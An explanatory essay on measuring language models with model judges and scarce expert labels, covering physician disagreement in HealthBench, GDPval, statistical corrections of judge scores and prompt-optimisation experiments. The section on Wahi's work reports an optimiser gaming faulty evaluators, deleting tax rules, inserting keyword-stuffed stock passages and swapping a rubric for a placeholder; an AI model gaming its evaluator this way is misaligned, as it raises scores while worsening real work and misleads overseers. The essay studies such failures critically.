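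Suppose a judge agrees with physicians 77.5% of the time, as often as they agree with each other. Over 1,000 cases with two physicians each, it scores 775 points, counting half a point for each physician it matches. It gets 112.5 of those points from the 225 cases where the physicians split, since it always matches one of them. The other 662.5 come from the 775 cases where the physicians agree, so it contradicts both physicians in about 112 cases, or one in nine of the 1,000.

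A third physician with the same rate of agreement would do this just as often. The comparison supports the claim that the grader is about as reliable as one physician, but a single physician's label is a fairly noisy standard. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the grader's 0.709 mainly to the limit that disagreement imposes. By this arithmetic, that limit is well above the physicians' own rate of agreement, so the grader could still be making many avoidable mistakes. They suggest reporting results separately for cases on which experts agree and cases on which they don't, which would show directly whether it is making such mistakes.

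Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made little difference, with a disagreement rate of 13.4%. A few unusually harsh physicians don't explain much of the disagreement either. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the overall rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

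Developers can avoid some disagreement by supplying missing facts or clarifying the question. But missing facts and unclear questions explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Some of it may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently, but HealthBench can't show how much because no physician judged the same case twice. In an earlier study of breast biopsies, pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

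### GDPval: experts who need an hour

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for work outside medicine. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work by models and people. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so the team also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the experts.

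Experts and the grader could each prefer the model's work (1), prefer the human's (0) or call a tie (0.5). If $H$ is the expert's verdict and $A$ the grader's, their agreement on one piece of work is

$$1 - |H - A|.$$

Opposite preferences score 0, and a tie paired with a preference scores 0.5. The grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% among the experts themselves.

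The five-point gap is larger than it sounds because the scale effectively starts at 50%. A grader that called everything a tie without opening a file would get 0.5 whenever the expert had a preference and 1 whenever the expert also called a tie. The experts are 20.8 points above 50% and the grader is 15.7 points above it, about a quarter less.

The grader also agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which is the work OpenAI would most want to measure. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own responses. Experts also agreed less with one another about strong models' work, because it was harder to distinguish from a professional's. A developer who checked the grader once on weak models would therefore overestimate its accuracy on later, stronger ones. OpenAI continues to recommend human experts for GDPval.

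HealthBench has a similar conflict. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, scored higher than answers written by physicians. GPT-4.1 was also the grader. Fixed criteria leave less room for favouritism than asking which answer is better, but they don't rule it out.

### Errors in the experts' own criteria

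Experts also make mistakes when they write criteria, and the Japanese adaptation documented some. A specialist revised each conversation with a language model's help, and two other physicians then reviewed the result. They flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems came from the original HealthBench criteria. That is roughly 2% of the thousand or so criteria in the sample. The true share is probably higher because the specialists had already corrected some faults, though Hisada and colleagues didn't choose the conversations at random.

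Some of the errors reversed the intended score. One criterion took away 8 points for telling a user what to do while emergency services were arriving. Another gave 10 points for "incorrectly" stating that an unknown herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines, although the statement is correct. For a conversation about an antidepressant, OpenAI had merged several physicians' lists of criteria, so an answer could earn 7 points for suggesting split doses and lose 10 for the same advice. One criterion was cut off mid-sentence: "Uses heavily technical terms like."

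A 2% error rate has little effect on an average over thousands of criteria, but it matters more if a developer uses the criteria as a training reward. A model trained on the emergency criterion would learn to leave out useful instructions, even if the grader applied it perfectly, because the criterion itself is wrong.

Experts can also share assumptions that are right only where they work. The rubric for a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, gave an answer 9 points for including Brazil's emergency numbers. Hisada's team found that after a plain translation into Japanese, none of 54 answers met this criterion. When physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 answers met it. With the other local corrections included, one answer's score rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

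Across all 79 conversations, the translated and adapted versions ranked 18 models in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is identical). In conversations that needed no change themselves, the grader reversed its verdict on 17.7% of the reworded criteria when it graded the same answers again. It also reversed its verdict on 7.3% of unchanged criteria, which measures its own inconsistency. The translated test would have been good enough for choosing between models, but training on it could have taught a model to give Japanese patients a Brazilian emergency number.

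### Making expert labels more reliable

Using several experts helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each physician is right 87% of the time and their errors are independent. Two of them would agree in about 77% of cases, close to the agreement rate in HealthBench, and a majority of three would be right about 95% of the time. If all three learned the same outdated rule, the majority would be no better than one of them.

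*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a check of this kind, in which three senior physicians judged 159 answers without seeing one another's verdicts. The grader passed if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is too generous, because a smaller test has a wider interval and is easier to pass. Hisada and colleagues treated one grader as good as another only if the whole interval for the difference between them lay above −0.03. This rule is stricter, since a grader could not qualify just because the test was small.

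Experts can also discuss the cases they disagree on and settle on a verdict, which is called adjudication. Hisada's team did this for 997 judgments. Measured against the settled verdicts, its best grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.851, slightly below the two sets of individual physicians' judgments, which scored 0.858 and 0.898. The physicians had an advantage because the settled verdicts were partly their own. The team presents the grader as exceeding physicians' agreement, but it compares 0.851 with a score of 0.756, which measures how well two individual physicians agreed with each other, not with the settled verdicts. The best grader was therefore close to a single physician, which is impressive for a model that ran on one graphics card.

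Adjudication works better when experts write down their reasons. If a physician only marks "not met", the team can't tell whether they objected to the answer or misread the criterion. In the herbal-mix case, the team could see what had gone wrong because a reviewer wrote that the 10 points should have been a large penalty. GDPval's experts also justified their choices, and their comments showed that GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, while the other leading models most often failed to follow instructions. Developers can use such comments to decide what to fix, which they can't do from a win rate alone.

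Experts can't defend any verdict on some cases, and letting them abstain keeps guesses out of the data. HealthBench's physicians could only choose "met" or "not met". GDPval's experts could call a tie, but a tie means that two pieces of work are equally good, not that the expert can't tell which is better. With an option such as "not enough information", HealthBench's physicians would probably have flagged some of the ambiguous conversations on which they often disagreed. Developers should report abstentions alongside agreement, because leaving out hard cases makes any evaluator look better. GDPval's 65.7% agreement, for example, excludes the 12 tasks, out of 220, that its grader couldn't handle reliably.

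Cheap model graders can help identify where experts should spend their time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about patient records, had five models grade the same work. They disagreed most about criteria that experts in an independent audit had judged under-specified, and those criteria went back to experts for revision. This method finds only faults that make models disagree. In the Japanese project, the language model that drafted the adaptations flagged several contradictions and unfinished sentences, but only the physicians caught the duplicated penalties and the criteria that demanded too much.

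## Correcting a judge's score with a few hundred labels

Every grader that Hisada and colleagues tested was stricter than the physicians. A developer who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can remove such a bias from the average score with a short calculation. Epidemiologists do this with screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for such tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect.

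### Working back from the pass rate

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The system it scores is right 60% of the time. Right answers that pass make up 54% of all answers (0.6 × 0.9), and wrong answers that pass make up 12% (0.4 × 0.3), so the system scores 66%.

The earlier formula for users' acceptance also gives a judge's pass rate, $f + c\,(t-f)$, where $c$ is the share of right answers, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. A developer who knows the pass rate and both error rates can solve for $c$:

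$$c = \frac{\text{pass rate} - f}{t - f}.$$

In the example, (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 returns 60%.

This judge's raw score is too high for systems that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for better ones. For example, a system that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. Because $t - f$ is 0.6, the raw score also shrinks every difference in accuracy to six-tenths of its true size, so an improvement of ten percentage points shows up as six.

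The developer has to estimate $t$ and $f$ from a calibration set of outputs that have both an expert label and a verdict from the judge. Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth, so any noise in the experts' labels also affects the correction.

### The cost of a weak judge

The calibration set is small, so the estimated rates are uncertain. For $n$ judged outputs, $m_R$ labelled right answers and $m_W$ labelled wrong ones, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by about

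$$\frac{1.96}{t-f}\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{c^2\,t(1-t)}{m_R} + \frac{(1-c)^2 f(1-f)}{m_W}},$$

where $a$ is the pass rate. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on how many outputs the experts have labelled. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each rate estimated from the labels, which makes the interval more reliable when labels are few.

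With 1,000 verdicts, 100 labelled right answers and 100 labelled wrong ones, the corrected score in the example is 60%, plus or minus 9.7 points. Unlimited verdicts with the same labels would reduce the margin only to 8.4 points. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 66%, plus or minus 2.9 points, a narrower interval that excludes the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of accuracy. The corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level, while the uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few levels.

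The formula divides by discrimination, so the interval is very wide when a judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and the correction is impossible when discrimination is zero. The lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' study had a discrimination of 0.08. If a developer corrected the readers' approval rate, an error of one percentage point in that rate would move the estimated accuracy by 12.5 points.

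### Choosing which outputs to label

Labels on right answers and labels on wrong answers reduce different terms of the formula, so an even split isn't always best. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot, for example ten right and ten wrong answers, to get rough error rates. The remaining labels then bring the totals close to the ratio

$$\frac{m_W}{m_R} = \left(\frac{1}{a} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-t}}.$$

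For the system that is right 60% of the time, this gives 94 wrong answers and 106 right ones, almost an even split. For a system that is right 20% of the time, it gives 141 wrong answers and 59 right ones. With unlimited verdicts, the interval for this second system is about ±10.4 points, compared with ±12.1 for an even split.

However, the comparison with an even split overstates the method's benefit. If the developer had labelled 200 random outputs from the weaker system, about 160 would have been wrong, and the same formula would have given an interval of ±10.0. The ratio is an approximation for judges that rarely make mistakes, and this judge makes many.

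Nobody knows which outputs are wrong until an expert has labelled them, so a developer might look for wrong answers among those the judge failed, but this distorts the error rates. Suppose experts label 100 outputs that passed and 100 that failed in the original example. The sample contains too many correct outputs that the judge failed, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be 82% instead of 90%, and its specificity also appears to be 82%. The "corrected" score is 75%, which is further from the true score than the raw 66%. The developer can avoid this by labelling a random sample, or by weighting the labels to restore the original proportions of passes and fails.

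### Six chatbots and their win rates

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers wanted to recover the win rates of six older models, from LLaMA-13B, which won 21% of its comparisons, to GPT-4, which won 85%. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. In each of 100 trials, they used a random tenth of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to check the result.

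The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and the true win rate measured what users liked rather than what was correct.

Removing bias can make a ranking worse if it adds too much noise. The table shows how often each method ranked all six models correctly.

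| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models well, so a correction based on few labels made them worse overall. The correction helped when it used four times as many labels.

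A developer with a few hundred human labels could instead report the share of labelled outputs that people accepted, without using the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, one of the six models, and found that the labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any judge's corrected score. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that its corrected score was more precise than the labels alone.

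The correction improves on the labels alone only if the judge is very accurate. A judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must get more than about 85% of each kind right in the most favourable case, where half the system's answers are right. If 80% of the system's answers are right, the threshold rises to about 89%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Those seven judges may still be useful, because the Rogan-Gladen correction wastes information. It uses the labels to estimate the judge's error rates but ignores how many of the labelled outputs were right.

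*Prediction-powered inference* uses both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a large number of machine predictions. To estimate an average, they take the average prediction and subtract the average error found on the labelled cases. For a judge, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this means

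$$\hat{c} = \text{pass rate on unlabelled outputs} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{judge}_j - \text{expert}_j).$$

Suppose experts label 200 random outputs and accept 120, while the judge accepts 132 of the same outputs. The judge's pass rate is too high by 12 in 200, or 6 percentage points. If its pass rate on all the other outputs is 66%, subtracting 6 points gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

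The method can partly correct for an unlucky sample. If 128 of the 200 outputs happened to be right, the labels alone would give 64%. But the judge would probably pass about 137 of these outputs, or 68.5%, compared with 66% of the others, which suggests that the sample is better than average. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 2.5-point difference and return 61.5%.

The prediction-powered estimate is also less sensitive than the Rogan-Gladen correction to a few unexpected verdicts. Suppose the sample contains 120 right and 80 wrong answers, as expected, but the judge passes 30 of the wrong ones instead of 24. Those six extra passes lower the prediction-powered estimate from 60% to 57%. They lower the Rogan-Gladen estimate from 60% to 54%, because that correction divides the error by the judge's discrimination.

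Plain prediction-powered inference has a weakness of its own. If the judge is poor, subtracting its errors adds more noise than its verdicts remove, and the result can be less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{c} = \text{expert pass rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on unlabelled} - \text{judge's rate on labelled}).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. The data determine the best value in between, which is about 0.64 in the example.

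*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these estimates. The table applies them to a system that is right 60% of the time, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and randomly chosen labels. The last column repeats the calculation for a weaker judge, which passes 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| Estimate | Interval from 200 labels | Labels needed for ±3 points | Interval from 200 labels, weaker judge |
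|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.6 | about 1,640 | ±21.8 |
| Labels alone | ±6.8 | about 1,020 | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered | ±5.8 | about 750 | ±8.1 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±5.3 | about 630 | ±6.5 |

The better judge doesn't help under the first method and helps modestly under the last. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, the tuned version is as precise as any estimate from the same data can be.

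Even that estimate is too imprecise for many decisions. If a developer labels 200 separate outputs from each of two systems, the interval for the difference is about ±7.5 points. Competing versions of a product often differ by less than that.

### When the mix of right and wrong answers changes

All the figures in the table apply when the experts have labelled a random sample of the outputs the judge is now scoring. Developers often have labels from an earlier version of the system instead. Suppose the 200 labels come from the version that was right 60% of the time, and a new version is right 80% of the time. The judge still passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so it passes 78% of the new version's answers.

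| Estimate | Old version (60% right) | New version (80% right), old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 66% | 78% |
| Labels alone | 60% | 60% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 60% | 80% |
| Prediction-powered | 60% | 72% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 60% | 68% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction gets the right answer because it assumes only that the judge's two error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error stays the same, but the judge scored the old version 6 points too high and scores the new one 2 points too low, because the new version produces fewer wrong answers for it to pass. Tuned prediction-powered inference does even worse because it gives more weight to the old labels.

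Lee and colleagues chose the Rogan-Gladen correction for this reason. They ran a similar simulation in which the new outputs were right 50% of the time and the labelled outputs were right between 25% and 75% of the time. Of the five estimates they compared, only theirs stayed unbiased.

The assumption that the judge's error rates stay the same can also fail, because a better system may have eliminated its obvious mistakes and kept the subtle ones. If the judge passes 45% of the new version's wrong answers instead of 30%, the raw score rises to 81%. Correcting it with the old rates gives 85%, although the system is right only 80% of the time. Training a system against the judge makes this kind of error more likely.

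The developer can't tell from old labels whether the judge's error rates have changed, so at least some labels need to be new. If there are enough new labels to cover a random sample of the new outputs, tuned prediction-powered inference is the better choice. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when most labels are old and there is reason to think the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as before.

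### How many labels a judge can replace

A more accurate judge would save more labels, but there is a limit when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the benefit by asking how many labels would give the same precision without a judge. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, $n$ labels and unlimited verdicts are worth

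$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels alone. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.385, so 200 labels are worth about 325. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can get more from the same pass-or-fail data without also using the content of the individual cases.

They then prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, so such a judge can at most double the effective number of labels, however many verdicts the developer collects.

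This is because good models make few mistakes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge passes 90% of its right answers and fails 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge fails 18, nine wrong and nine right. An answer that fails is therefore equally likely to be right or wrong, even though 90% of the judge's verdicts are correct. By the formula, each label combined with this judge's scores is worth 1.64 labels used alone.

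In Dorner and colleagues' tests, the gain was usually smaller than the theoretical maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they marked models' answers using another model's answers as the key. The value of the labels more than doubled only when the strongest judges of the time marked a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers, using GPT-4 as the judge nearly doubled the labels' value for some models but never reached double. Letting a judge state its confidence instead of a plain verdict helped, but the value stayed below double when the judge and the model were about equally good.

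They also show how an accurate judge can put models in the wrong order. Suppose the answer key consists of a judge's own answers, which are right 84% of the time, as GPT-4's were on MMLU. A perfect model would score 84%, because it would lose a point wherever the judge was wrong. A model that was right 90% of the time and shared the judge's mistakes on the other 10% would score 94% and rank first.

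In this example the judge underrates one model by 16 points and overrates the other by 4. A correction measured on one model can therefore be wrong for another, so the number of labels needed grows with the number of models. These labels are needed even when the judge agrees with experts at a high rate. If a developer knows only that a judge agrees with experts 85% of the time, the judge's scores can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart.

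The limit of two applies when judging is about as hard as answering, and the gain can be larger when judging is easier. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if the judge's error rate is $\epsilon$ times the model's, its verdicts can multiply the value of the labels by at most $2/\epsilon$. In the running example, the judge is wrong 18% of the time and the system 40% of the time, so the limit is about 4.4. The actual gain is only 1.63, so a judge that is much more accurate than the model doesn't guarantee a large saving. Detailed criteria like HealthBench's could help by making judging easier than answering.

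### Adding more judges

A developer can also combine several judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping weak judges, instead of only the most accurate ones as is usual, when the developer has labels to estimate how much weight each judge deserves. A judge that picks the better of two answers only 30% of the time is as informative as one that picks it 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts. If the judges make their mistakes independently, only a judge that is right exactly half the time adds nothing.

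Li tested this on four benchmarks with known answers. She used the labels for half of the cases to weight each judge by its record and to adjust the combined probability, then tested the result on the other half. She measured log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities. Using every judge gave a lower log loss than using the top five on all four benchmarks, including two with only 350 and 419 cases. On RewardBench 2, log loss fell from 0.013 to 0.006 when the panel grew from five judges to 174.

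The difference between those losses may matter little in practice, because a loss of 0.013 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98.7%, and 0.006 to about 99.4%. Without the final adjustment, dropping weak judges sometimes improved the results. Running 174 judges also costs more than running five, and judges that make the same mistakes add little information.

### Errors that differ between groups

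A single pair of error rates can hide differences between kinds of output. Suppose half the labelled answers are short and half are long. The judge passes 90% of right answers in both groups, but it passes 20% of wrong short answers and 40% of wrong long ones. Its overall false-positive rate is 30%, as in the running example. A new version of the system is still right 60% of the time, but 90% of its answers are long. The judge passes 69% of them all, and the Rogan-Gladen correction returns 65%, so the system appears to have improved by five points only because more of its answers are long.

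Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. In this example, this gives 60% for both groups. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into a single maximum-likelihood estimate (the value that makes the observed data most probable). It also has a version for judges whose reliability varies between groups of cases.

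Correcting short and long answers separately also takes more labels. If 200 labels are split evenly between the two groups, only about 40 of them are for long answers that are wrong. With the new version's mix of short and long answers, the interval around the combined score is about ±14 points. A single correction for all answers has an interval of ±8.6 points, though it is five points off. With so few labels, correcting for one group difference can add more error than it removes.

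*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) tests a method that looks for such groups automatically. The judge, Meta's Muse Glimmer, compares two answers and outputs its confidence that people would prefer the first. The method adjusts this confidence to match how often people choose that answer within many overlapping groups at once, a property called *multicalibration*. If the judge is 80% confident in the longer answer but people choose it only 65% of the time, the method lowers the confidence for comparisons of that kind. The method finds groups using numerical representations of the two answers, and a developer can also supply groups that are already known.

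On five datasets of human preferences, the method typically reduced errors linked to the order of the answers by 64%, to their length by 60% and to whether they came from the judge's own model family by 46%. It also chose the preferred answer 4.6 percentage points more often on average. When the groups were supplied directly, length-related errors fell by about another third. Most competing methods used no labels, which gave this one an advantage, but it also did better than methods that fitted a single correction to the same labels.

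The evidence is weaker for developers who have only a few hundred labels. The largest dataset had 73,900 comparisons, and four-fifths of them were available for fitting the correction in each round. The remaining error linked to answer order was 2.8% on that dataset but 13.4% on the smallest, which had 709 comparisons. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* also warns that the method may not protect groups that are rare or missing in the labelled data.

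## A judge built from fifteen expert-scored code directories

A developer can use expert labels to correct a judge's average score, and also to improve the judge by rewriting its instructions until its verdicts match the experts'. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic rewriting in commercial use. One language model rewrote another's instructions, and software kept the version that scored best. The models' parameters stayed the same.

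Nine of the ten sets of test cases came from contract and compliance review, where an agent followed instructions for finding problem clauses. In the tenth, a judge followed instructions for rating a directory of source code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness.

### How 15 scored directories became 54

The code judge tended to be too generous. It scored one service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, although the service kept allocating memory without releasing it. The human expert gave the service 1 because it would crash under sustained load. The judge also gave 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and described the library's error handling as defensive.

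To measure such gaps, senior engineers scored 15 code directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label 39 more directories.

With one set of instructions, the judge exactly matched the engineers' scores on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on 51.9% of all 54. Wahi treats the difference as overfitting, meaning that tuning had fitted the instructions to those 15 directories rather than to expert judgment in general.

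Luck alone can produce much of such a gap. Suppose an optimiser tries ten versions of the instructions, each of which would match the experts half the time in the long run. If their results are independent, the best of the ten will match about 70% of the time on 15 directories and about 60% on 54. The optimiser keeps that version, but on new directories it will match only about half the time.

The two percentages also measure different things. The judge matched the reference scores for 12 of the 15 tuning directories and 28 of all 54 (51.9%). If the engineers scored those 15, as Wahi seems to imply, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. A model wrote the reference scores for those 39, so the 51.9% mostly measures how often two models agree.

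The labelling model's average error of 0.3 points was measured on the same 15 directories it was tuned on, so it may have been less accurate on other directories too. Where the labelling model and the judge disagreed, the judge may have been right. They may also have agreed on scores that no engineer would give. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes this risk for judges checked only against other models.

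The fall from 80% to 41% is too large for sampling noise to explain, but it reflects both overfitting and the labelling model's own errors. Engineers could help separate the two by scoring 15 of the other 39 directories. Wahi acknowledges the problem and says the alternative was no benchmark at all.

### Six rounds of rewriting

Wahi used the 54 directories to test five changes to the judge's instructions:

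| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original instructions) | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for code that leaks memory | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for interfaces that never close their subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 28 | 0.57 |

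He concludes that rewriting a rubric achieves little, while constraining the form of the judge's output works. He measures round 6 against round 5, which had the lowest result of the six rounds, and finds a gain of five directories, or 9.3 percentage points. Compared with the original instructions, the gain is three directories, or 5.6 points.

If the two rounds were separate samples, the 95% interval for that difference would run from −13 to +24 points. Both rounds scored the same directories, so the real interval is probably narrower, but its width depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction, which Wahi doesn't report. In the most favourable case, three verdicts changed from wrong to right and none changed back. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Even for the gain of five directories over round 5, that probability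 would be about 6%.

The improvement may still be real. The average error also fell, and Wahi reports that rerunning an unchanged set usually moved the result by at most one case, though most of his sets had fewer than 20 cases. Putting the reasons first should also help because a language model writes from left to right, so a score written first can't depend on reasons written after it. That argument alone could justify the change, which is easy to make.

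The evidence against rewriting rubrics is weaker, because with only 54 directories, a new rubric that improved agreement by five points could easily have appeared to change nothing.

### When the optimiser follows the evaluator's mistakes

Wahi describes three cases in which the optimiser edited instructions to fit an evaluator's mistake. In one contract set, the software that loaded reviewers' decisions marked a clause as acceptable whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agreement that lacked its mandatory tax clauses therefore counted as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made the agent worse at its job.

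Another judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with the reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain words. The optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of those words. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but according to Wahi the agent was no more precise at finding problems.

The size of that jump is uncertain because the two percentages must come from different groups of cases, such as 3 out of 13 and 12 out of 15. The compliance sets, in which explanations were scored, had at most 19 cases each, and no single total of 19 or fewer can give both percentages.

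The third mistake was in the software around an early version of the code judge. The optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge responded with prose without scores. The software filled in each missing score with a default of 3. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the software selected the placeholder as the best version of the rubric. Only a human audit caught the mistake.

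In an invented example, engineers score four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge scores them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge is wrong by 1.25 points on average, while a program that always prints 3 is wrong by 0.5. Average error doesn't show that the program can't tell a good directory from a bad one.

Wahi's remedy is to let fixed rules overrule model judges. For example, software now rejects an edit if the new instructions no longer ask for the expected output, even if a model reviewer has approved the edit. The software also reruns the cases after each edit. Six times, the model reviewer approved an edit that lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the software reversed the edit.

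### What frozen test cases can detect

To detect overfitting, Wahi's software splits a set of cases into training and test cases before any rewriting and never changes the split. The models that diagnose failures and draft edits receive only the training cases. After each round, the software records the overall pass rate on the test cases and warns if the training pass rate has risen but the test pass rate hasn't.

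On the largest set, of 100 cases, one run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points (nine cases) on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points (two cases) on the 19 test cases. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence, and this is the only improvement he claims generalises. But two extra passes out of 19 are weak evidence, because the number of passes can change by one on an unchanged set.

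The other test sets are even smaller, with four to eight cases each. Sets with fewer than 20 cases, including all seven compliance sets, have no test cases.

Even a large frozen test set could have missed the deleted tax rules, the stock phrases and the empty rubric. The same software loaded the labels for training and test cases, so it could have inverted both. The judge would have rewarded the same stock phrases in any explanation, and a default score of 3 would probably have outperformed the lenient judge on new directories too. Frozen test cases show whether a gain extends to new cases according to the same evaluator, but a developer needs an audit set to find errors in the evaluator.

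### Combining judges with about eighty ratings

In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about small sets of human ratings. Their method, developed at Stanford and American Express, has a language model write 17 judges for a task, most of which check a single criterion. It adds candidates from a library of 48 existing measures, runs the 30 most relevant on outputs that people have rated, and combines the five that best predict the ratings.

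The weights come from partial least squares, a form of regression suited to many overlapping measures and few ratings. If $X$ contains the measures' standardised scores and $y$ contains the ratings minus their average, the weights are

$$w = \frac{X^\top y}{\lVert X^\top y \rVert},$$

so each measure's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. The method finally drops any newly written judge with a negative weight, since the model wrote those judges to reward good outputs.

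Ryan and colleagues measured success with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of output pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Without ties, a correlation of 0.38 means that 69% of pairs are in the right order. This measure would have exposed Wahi's default score of 3, because a constant score can't rank outputs. The table compares the combined score with a single judge that received the instructions originally given to human raters.

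| Task | Single judge (Qwen3-32B) | Combined score (Qwen3-32B) | Single judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Combined score (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Code edits | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The combined score did better in nine of ten comparisons, often by a small margin. The exception was travel plans with GPT-4o-mini, a task with only 37 rated outputs for training.

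In tests with 5 to 640 ratings, the results stopped improving at around 80. Even then, the method can have learned very little from the ratings. On code edits, where the "ratings" recorded whether users had accepted an edit, its correlation was only about 0.15. In *When Human Feedback Is Scarce, How Do You Evaluate AI?* (2026), American Express calls the method a "reliable proxy for how people actually judge quality", which is too generous for correlations this low.

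With fewer than 80 ratings, the main danger is that a measure matches them by chance. If the 48 library measures were all unrelated to quality and independent of one another, the best of them would still typically show an ordinary correlation of about 0.6 with 15 ratings, and just under 0.3 with 80. Ryan and colleagues saw signs of this on the travel plans, where leaving out the library raised Kendall's correlation from 0.33 to 0.43 on the cases they used for design decisions. Their software therefore uses only the newly written judges when a developer has fewer than 80 ratings.

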